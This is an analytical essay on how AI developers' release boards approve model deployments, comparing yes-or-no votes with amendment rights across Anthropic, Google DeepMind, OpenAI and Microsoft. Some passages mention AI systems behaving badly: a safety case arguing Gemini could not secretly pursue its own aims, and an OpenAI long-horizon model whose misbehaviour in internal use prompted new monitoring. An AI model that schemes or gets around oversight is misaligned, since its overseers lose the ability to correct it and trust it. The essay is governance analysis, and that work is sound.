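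Anthropic's board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. This is a stronger check than at OpenAI, where leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. Even with this check, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The February version made the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. That commitment worked like a reviewer's promise to reject anything above a fixed limit. Anthropic no longer makes this promise unconditionally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic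 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Whichever side is right, a promise to refuse gives a board little bargaining power if everyone expects the company to rewrite it when refusing becomes expensive.

### Who restricted Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave it only to a few partners, for defensive work. A cautious director might have proposed the same restriction as an amendment.

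The public record does not show who proposed the limited release. In its system card for the model, Anthropic writes that "we decided" on it and names no person or committee. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for hacking. The formal assessment concluded that catastrophic risks were low, and Anthropic decided the most important term of the release outside that assessment.

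Anthropic had reviewed the model once before any customer used it, in a 24-hour alignment check to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. It then gave staff access to an early version on 24 February. Anthropic had never run such a check before an internal launch. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a section on such reviews.

The policy also requires each report to cover decisions made since the previous one to use certain models internally. These include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The requirement might not apply to the coding agent's engineers, since six weeks of unfiltered use is not necessarily autonomous research. But if their model posed much greater risks than earlier ones, their use of it would be reported to the directors and trustees even if no one submitted a release proposal.

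*Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's risk analysis came late. The policy required the company to publish an analysis when it "publicly" deployed the model. The post cites partners' testimonials and one of Anthropic's documents as evidence that some partners had the model well before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic could reply that the public deployment began that day, when about 40 more organisations got access. The critic considers that distinction unprincipled, and it is at least convenient for Anthropic.

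Seven months later, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products with different terms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in those fields have to apply. The coding agent's developer could do something similar, with a strict filter for 40,000 customers and a looser one for 500 vetted companies. A board that voted only on whether to release "the model" would leave nearly all of these terms to the drafter.

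### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot delay or change a release. One reviewer, the AI evaluation group METR, saw a private version of the August report and other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

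METR published its review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the Risk Report came out. A review that late can improve the next report but is little use to directors deciding on the current release. Anthropic's policy includes an aim to complete outside reviews before the directors and trustees consider a report, and making this compulsory would be worthwhile.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the announcement and the system card's conclusion can both be true.

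The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. If the November announcement is about Anthropic's research as a whole, and no single model has crossed the threshold, the requirement may not yet apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, but the trustees could request a review themselves without settling whether one is required.

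### Google DeepMind's launch forum

According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", and other reviews cover the products that Google builds on those models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 17 April 2026) adds a procedure for severe risks. If a model reaches a critical capability level, meaning that it could cause severe harm without further safeguards, staff prepare the safeguards and write a safety case, which argues with evidence that they have reduced the danger to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available.

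Under this rule, a model cannot go into general release without explicit approval, whereas OpenAI's directors have to step in to stop one. But the rule as summarised applies to general availability, so a limited release like that of Mythos Preview might not need the same approval.

It is unclear whether the Launch Review forum is the body that approves safety cases, who its members are, or who can overrule it. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section on governance "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so somebody makes these decisions. The company could answer most of the open questions by naming them.

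It is also not public whether the forum can change a proposal. If it can, it has reason to be careful, because replacing the coding agent's filter would undermine a safety case based on tests of the old filter.

Reviewing models and products separately creates another risk. The forum might approve the coding agent's model because of a filter in the product. If the product team loosened the filter two months later, its reviewers might consider the change minor without realising that the model's safety case depended on the filter.

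### The Microsoft–OpenAI board

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Certain capabilities would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", for example in another company's product. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed this way.

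In 2022, Microsoft bypassed the joint board and quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had cleared it, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their account.

Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also describes a test in India. It reports that OpenAI's lead counsel denied the allegations in the account it covers, but it is unclear whether the denial covered the test.

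IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts Farrow's version of the second incident, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. IBTimes UK treats this as an allegation, adding "if accurate".

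Both accounts deserve some caution. The *New Yorker* article drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI and started rival companies, and who had reasons to be critical of Altman. Still, it should be easy to check the panel's records to see whether it approved a feature, which is presumably why Toner asked for them.

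### Checking that the company deployed what the board approved

If the account of the Indian test is right, the joint board's voting rule was irrelevant because Microsoft never asked for a vote. Microsoft ran Bing, and OpenAI's objection did not stop the test. A joint board has this weakness whenever one company can deploy a model without the other's help. Unless Microsoft already had a working copy, OpenAI could have kept control by withholding the model until the board approved each use in writing.

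In the second incident, records of the panel's decisions apparently existed, but until Toner asked for them, the directors were relying on the word of an executive who wanted to launch. Her request took little effort, and any board could make it routine by requiring the signed approval before each launch.

Anthropic's safeguards were incomplete, although the approval was real. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous biology. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the document, notes that the company had previously missed the gap and now raised its rating of the risk, though still no higher than "low". The post counts this as one of two risks that had increased since the last report.

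The exchanges involved contractors, who were probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, and Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself. But the people who approved the February report had accepted a rating that did not account for the gap. Letting the directors amend the report would not have helped, because they could have demanded stronger filters without learning that the existing ones were off.

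In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with each Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. An outside firm also reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had signed the report without finding out whether the filters worked.

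Employees may be a better source of warnings. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report, and one who works on the filters might notice if it described them falsely. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the directors get quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent requirement to keep its directors informed.

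A good check on the coding agent would be simple. On launch day and after every update, someone who does not work for the head of product would compare the model version, filter settings and customer list with the approved proposal. If the board had required the company to keep logs for 90 days, the same person could ask on 1 May to see a log from 1 March. If the company was still deleting logs after 30 days, that log would be gone.

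A yes-or-no rule makes this comparison a little easier, because the board approves the text exactly as the drafter submitted it. After a meeting with several spoken amendments, directors and engineers may remember different versions. A board that amends proposals can avoid this by writing out the final terms and voting on them as a whole.

### The bodies compared

"Not specified" means the company's published policy does not settle the question. OpenAI's rows are based on its April 2025 framework and its later agreements with the two attorneys general.

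| Body | Who drafts | May it change the terms? | May it raise items? | Who can overrule it? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts | Presumably | Presumably | Presumably the board | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards |
| Anthropic's board | Internal experts | Not specified | Not specified | The trust can remove a majority of directors | Changes to the policy |
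| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Internal experts | Not specified | It can require an outside review | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Its powers; record of votes unknown |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Its existence and role; record of decisions unknown |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Microsoft reportedly bypassed it | A short description from 2023 |
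| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with no team named | It can recommend changes | It can rule that a launch needs review | Leadership | Tests and reasons for major releases, but not necessarily its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Staff, with no team named | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Its powers; record of interventions unknown |

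## One model release decided under different voting rules

A release board that can only vote yes or no may have to accept much weaker safeguards than it wants. A right to amend solves this, but only if somebody submits the release. The best argument against amendment is that nobody has tested the amended version, but a board can largely address this by requiring new tests before launch. A company that prefers a yes-or-no rule can reduce the rule's faults through measures such as separate votes and independent evidence.

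### From no safeguards to no release

The possible releases of the coding agent can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0, where the company sells it with no safeguards, to 10, where the company does not release it. The head of product wants a 2, which means selling it to all 40,000 customers with a basic filter and no logs. The directors want a 7, which means selling it to 500 vetted customers with a stronger filter and 90-day logs. Each side likes a release less the further it is from that side's ideal, whether it is stricter or looser.

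If the directors reject a proposal, they get a 10, which is three points from their ideal of 7. Under a yes-or-no rule, they will accept anything from 4 up, by the same logic as Oregon's school budgets, so the head of product proposes a 4. If the directors can amend the proposal, they change the 4 to a 7 and pass it. The head of product, whose ideal is 2, accepts this because 7 is closer to it than 10. The result is the same if the directors can amend only towards stricter safeguards.

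Now suppose a cautious lawyer drafts the proposal and wants a 9, with a dozen customers and a person approving every command the agent runs. The directors prefer a 9 to no release, so they accept it under a yes-or-no rule and also under a rule that only lets them tighten the terms.

| Rule | Drafter wants 2 | Drafter wants 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4 | 9 |
| One-way amendment, stricter only | 7 | 9 |
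| Free amendment | 7 | 7 |

The 7 in the last column holds only if the lawyer has to carry out the amended plan. Approval often permits a release without ordering one, and the lawyer would rather have no release than a 7. If the lawyer could withdraw the proposal, the directors could get an 8 at best. Conditional approval has the same limit, because the lawyer could decline to meet the condition.

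All these results also assume that the vote binds the company. If the vote is only advisory, the head of product can release the agent at 2. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) found only one ethics board at an AI company that could make binding decisions. This was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content. An outside board can bind a company by contract, but Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to resist giving up that much power.

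They also discuss how such boards should vote. Their list of choices includes quorums and proxies, but not whether a board may amend a proposal. They warn that requiring too large a majority may bias the board towards inaction.

For a release, that bias can help the board. Suppose five directors have ideals of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If approval takes three votes, a 4 passes with the support of the first three. If it takes four, the head of product also needs the director at 8, who would rather have no release than anything below 6, so the head of product has to propose a 6. Requiring the fourth vote reduces the gap between the proposal and the median director's ideal of 7 from three points to one, without allowing amendments.

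### A model that nobody submits

Suppose instead that the company's engineers already use the model, with safeguards at 3. The head of product is content with a 3 and submits nothing, knowing that the directors would change any proposal to a 7. The directors cannot use their right to amend, however broad, without a proposal.

Letting directors raise items would help, but how much depends on what they may propose. If they can propose new terms, the board will adopt a 7. If they can only propose stopping the engineers' use, a majority will vote to stop, because 10 is closer to 7 than 3 is. The head of product can then propose a 4, one point better for the directors than the 3, and they will accept it because the alternative is now a 10.

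The four-vote rule would hurt the board here. Unless they expect a better proposal soon, directors at 5 and 6 would rather keep a 3 than stop altogether, so a motion to stop gets only three votes and fails. If the board does nothing, a new model stays off the market, but a model already in use keeps running. A company could avoid this by making permission for internal use expire after, say, 60 days, so that the drafter would have to ask for a vote.

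Developers' rules are weaker for internal use than for releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases, and that some researchers suspect companies largely lack formal procedures for internal use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

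Keeping a model off the market does not make it safe. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, a summary of a November 2026 Axios story, reports that staff at both companies feared their new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) says that thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, from a company that never meant to release it.

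In 2022 the police equipment maker Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, which had two official meetings a year. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which drew attention to the plan but also effectively ended the board. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

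### Who answers for the terms

Supporters of a yes-or-no rule can fairly claim that it leaves no doubt about who wrote the terms. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) worry that spreading responsibility more widely leads to "organized irresponsibility", in which everyone can deny having been in control. They want institutions to have a formal veto, limited to dangers defined in advance, with appeals and protection for people who use it.

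In a simple model in their paper, responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more people take part. With *n* people, the enforceable share is 0.95<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, or about 13 percent for six people. A binding veto raises it to 100 percent. These figures are assumed, not measured, and the model compares a veto only with advice. A board that can amend a proposal can still reject it, so the model does not support removing the power to amend.

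Recording who proposed each amendment would also keep authorship clear, but outsiders benefit only if the company publishes the record. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week but does not publish them.

Knowing who wrote a proposal also doesn't show everyone who influenced it. In the numerical example, the head of product writes the whole proposal, but proposes a 4 instead of a 2 because the directors would have rejected a 2. A reporter who read only the proposal and the vote would miss the board's influence.

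### Reviewers who defend their own changes

A director who designs a new filter has a reason to think well of it. If an engineer later warns that the filter is failing, the director may be slower to listen than someone who didn't help design it.

Auditors try to avoid this problem by staying out of the work they check. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a system that most listed companies use. Product teams manage the risks of what they build, and risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors take no part in core operations and report to the board of directors on whether the company is managing its risks well. Directors who rewrite a filter do part of the product team's job, so they are no longer well placed to judge the result.

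But the drafter has the same bias, and usually more to gain from the release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They found that it did not define "severe harm" or specify which teams would use the model. A ban on amendment would not fix such omissions. Even directors who changed nothing have a decision to defend once they vote yes.

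Having someone other than the author check each version is better protection. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, describes such a check in the guidelines for training runs that OpenAI published in September 2026. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk. The team must respond before senior managers decide whether to use their vetoes. A release board could ask for a dissent report on the drafter's proposal and another on any major amendment of its own.

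Internal auditors could check whether the board follows its own rules. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors examine release approvals, routes for raising concerns, and managers' powers to override safeguards. They expect such audits to cost less and stay accurate for longer than tests of models, because decision procedures change more slowly than models do. Schuett cautions that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it.

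On balance, the worry that reviewers will defend their own changes is another good reason for directors not to design filters. It is a much weaker reason to stop them from limiting the number of customers or lengthening the logs, because those changes take little invention and give a director little to be proud of.

### Has anyone tested the amended version?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a system "in a given context". If the directors replace the coding agent's filter, they can learn little about the new one from the 200 attempts to get past the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes more generally that each change to a system may alter its risks and invalidate earlier evidence.

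Even a small change can do a lot of damage. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case cites two examples from ordinary software. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases are reasons not to let directors improvise a new filter at a meeting and launch it the next morning.

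But these were updates to software already in use, not amendments by a board, so a yes-or-no rule for releases would not have prevented them. Any developer that updates its models needs a way to test changes after approval, and it can use the same procedure for changes the board requests.

That procedure does not have to start from the beginning each time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, recommends first analysing what each change affects. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the system's core behaviour may need a new evaluation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests linking each claim in a safety case to the part of the system it concerns, so that engineers can see which claims a change affects.

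| Amendment | Evidence that probably still holds | Work needed before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 vetted customers instead of 40,000 | The simulated break-ins and the filter tests | Check how the company vets customers |
| 90-day logs instead of 30-day logs | The simulated break-ins and the filter tests | Check storage, security and privacy |
| A different filter | The simulated break-ins, which the company ran with the filter off | Repeat the 200 attempts, and test whether the filter blocks legitimate work |
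| Hospitals added as customers | Some of the simulated break-ins and filter tests | Analyse the new risks and test in hospital systems |

The board could approve the release on condition that outside testers get past the new filter no more than once in 200 attempts. Ethics boards do something similar when they approve a study subject to changes, except that they check revised documents instead of requiring a test. If the filter passes, the release goes ahead at roughly the strictness the directors wanted, with evidence about the version customers will use. If it fails, the proposal returns to the board.

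The directors would need to word the condition carefully. If each attempt succeeded independently at the old rate of 3 percent, an unimproved filter would pass less than 2 percent of the time. But a filter that failed on 1 percent of attempts, twice the rate the condition seems to allow, would pass about 40 percent of the time. If the head of product could run the test three times and report only the best result, that filter would pass about 79 percent of the time. The board should therefore choose the testers and see every result.

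OpenAI did something similar with a model that works on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It added safeguards, including a new monitoring system, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour and that what they missed was minor. The company then restored limited access.

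Replaying known failures is a fairly weak test because it cannot reveal new ones. Still, this case suggests that the argument against untested amendments rests on too much trust in the original version. OpenAI had tested this model before anyone changed it, and the tests missed the failures. Westover goes further, arguing that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If that is right, a drafter's safety case deserves much less deference than the argument assumes.

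The argument does succeed against amendments that take effect without a new test. It also shows that amending a proposal can delay a release. Two more weeks with outside testers may mean a missed launch date, and the directors should count that delay against the amendment.

### Faults of the yes-or-no rule and their remedies

Allowing amendments fixes only some of the faults that critics find in a yes-or-no rule. Each fault also has at least one remedy that doesn't change the drafter's text.

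| Fault | Would a right to amend cure it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The board relies on the drafter's information | No | Independent evidence |
| The proposal combines good and bad items | Yes | Separate votes |
| A deadline makes rejection costly | Only for changes the company can make in time | A right to raise items early; written reasons |
| The drafter keeps resubmitting | Largely, because the board can settle the terms itself | Limits on resubmission; written reasons |
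| The drafter submits nothing | No | A right to raise items |

If the head of product describes a 4 as a 7, the directors will approve it under any of the rules. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can mislead a board, intentionally or not, by withholding or overemphasising facts, providing them late, or burying them in long documents. They recommend checking several sources against each other and expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective.

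Outside review takes time that a board may not have. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months. A board that receives a proposal nine days before launch doesn't have time for a review like that. It can't rely on an annual audit either, because major models come out about every 110 days, according to an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. The board therefore needs testers who already have access to the model.

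The board also needs its own money to pay outside auditors. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder to punish the board for an unwelcome decision. An auditor that the company pays directly may be reluctant to offend it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines this problem and alternatives to direct payment. The same auditors could check what happens after the vote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own safety rules.

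Suppose the head of product combines two items in one proposal. The first, a customer release with a strict filter, is worth 5 points to the directors. The second, which lets engineers keep using the model without a filter, is worth −4. Together they are worth 1 point more than rejecting both, so the proposal passes. If any director could demand separate votes, the board would approve the release and reject the unfiltered use, without amending either item.

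Separate votes are dangerous when one item depends on another. If directors voted separately on the release to the 40,000 customers and on the filter, they might approve the release and reject the filter. The drafter should therefore be able to mark items that must be voted on together, and the security team should check that those items depend on each other. Without that check, the drafter could prevent separate votes on any group of items by marking them this way.

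**Deadlines.** Suppose the company has announced the launch and signed contracts, and the directors think breaking these commitments would be as bad as moving the release two points further from their ideal. Having no release is now as bad for them as a release five points from their ideal, instead of three, so they will accept anything from 2 up, and the head of product gets exactly the release they wanted.

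Amendment helps less here than one might expect. If a 7 would take another six weeks of engineering, the release would miss its date, and the delay would lower the directors' satisfaction by two points, to the same level as a 5 that was ready on time. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of several cases, finds that rapid deployment cycles can weaken ethical oversight, and it calls for bodies that can delay a deployment when necessary.

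The simplest remedy is to vote earlier. If directors had the right to put items on the agenda, they could set the standard for the filter in January, before anyone promises customers a March release of the agent. The company could also forbid staff to announce a release date before the board votes.

Written reasons would make a hurried approval easier to spot. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that each decision-maker claim in writing that they understand a decision well enough to make it. They would have to be able to explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

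The proposal responds to time pressure and to the growing use of AI to write safety documents, which can look coherent even if no person understands them. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. A director could presumably pass such a test and still give in to the deadline. But the director would find it awkward to sign a statement the day before launch that listed "how the filter performs after two weeks" among the things they did not understand.

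Suppose the directors reject a proposal of 4 by three votes to two, and the head of product resubmits it unchanged every month. If there is a one in five chance each month that one opponent gives in, the proposal has about a 67 percent chance of passing within five months.

The board could limit resubmission, but the limit should apply only to unchanged proposals. It could refuse to reconsider a rejected proposal for six months while accepting a revised version at any time. A cap on the total number of proposals could make things worse. If the drafter gets only one attempt, the directors have to take a 4 or lose the release. If the drafter can try again, directors who are known to be patient can refuse a 4 and hold out for a 5 or a 6.

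Written reasons make that limit workable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some rules already require developers to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment. Reasons for a refusal are at least as useful. If the directors write that testers get past the filter too often, the head of product cannot satisfy them by changing the font or adding a week to the logs. Someone other than the head of product would have to decide whether a new version answers the objection, because otherwise the head of product could resubmit the same release indefinitely.
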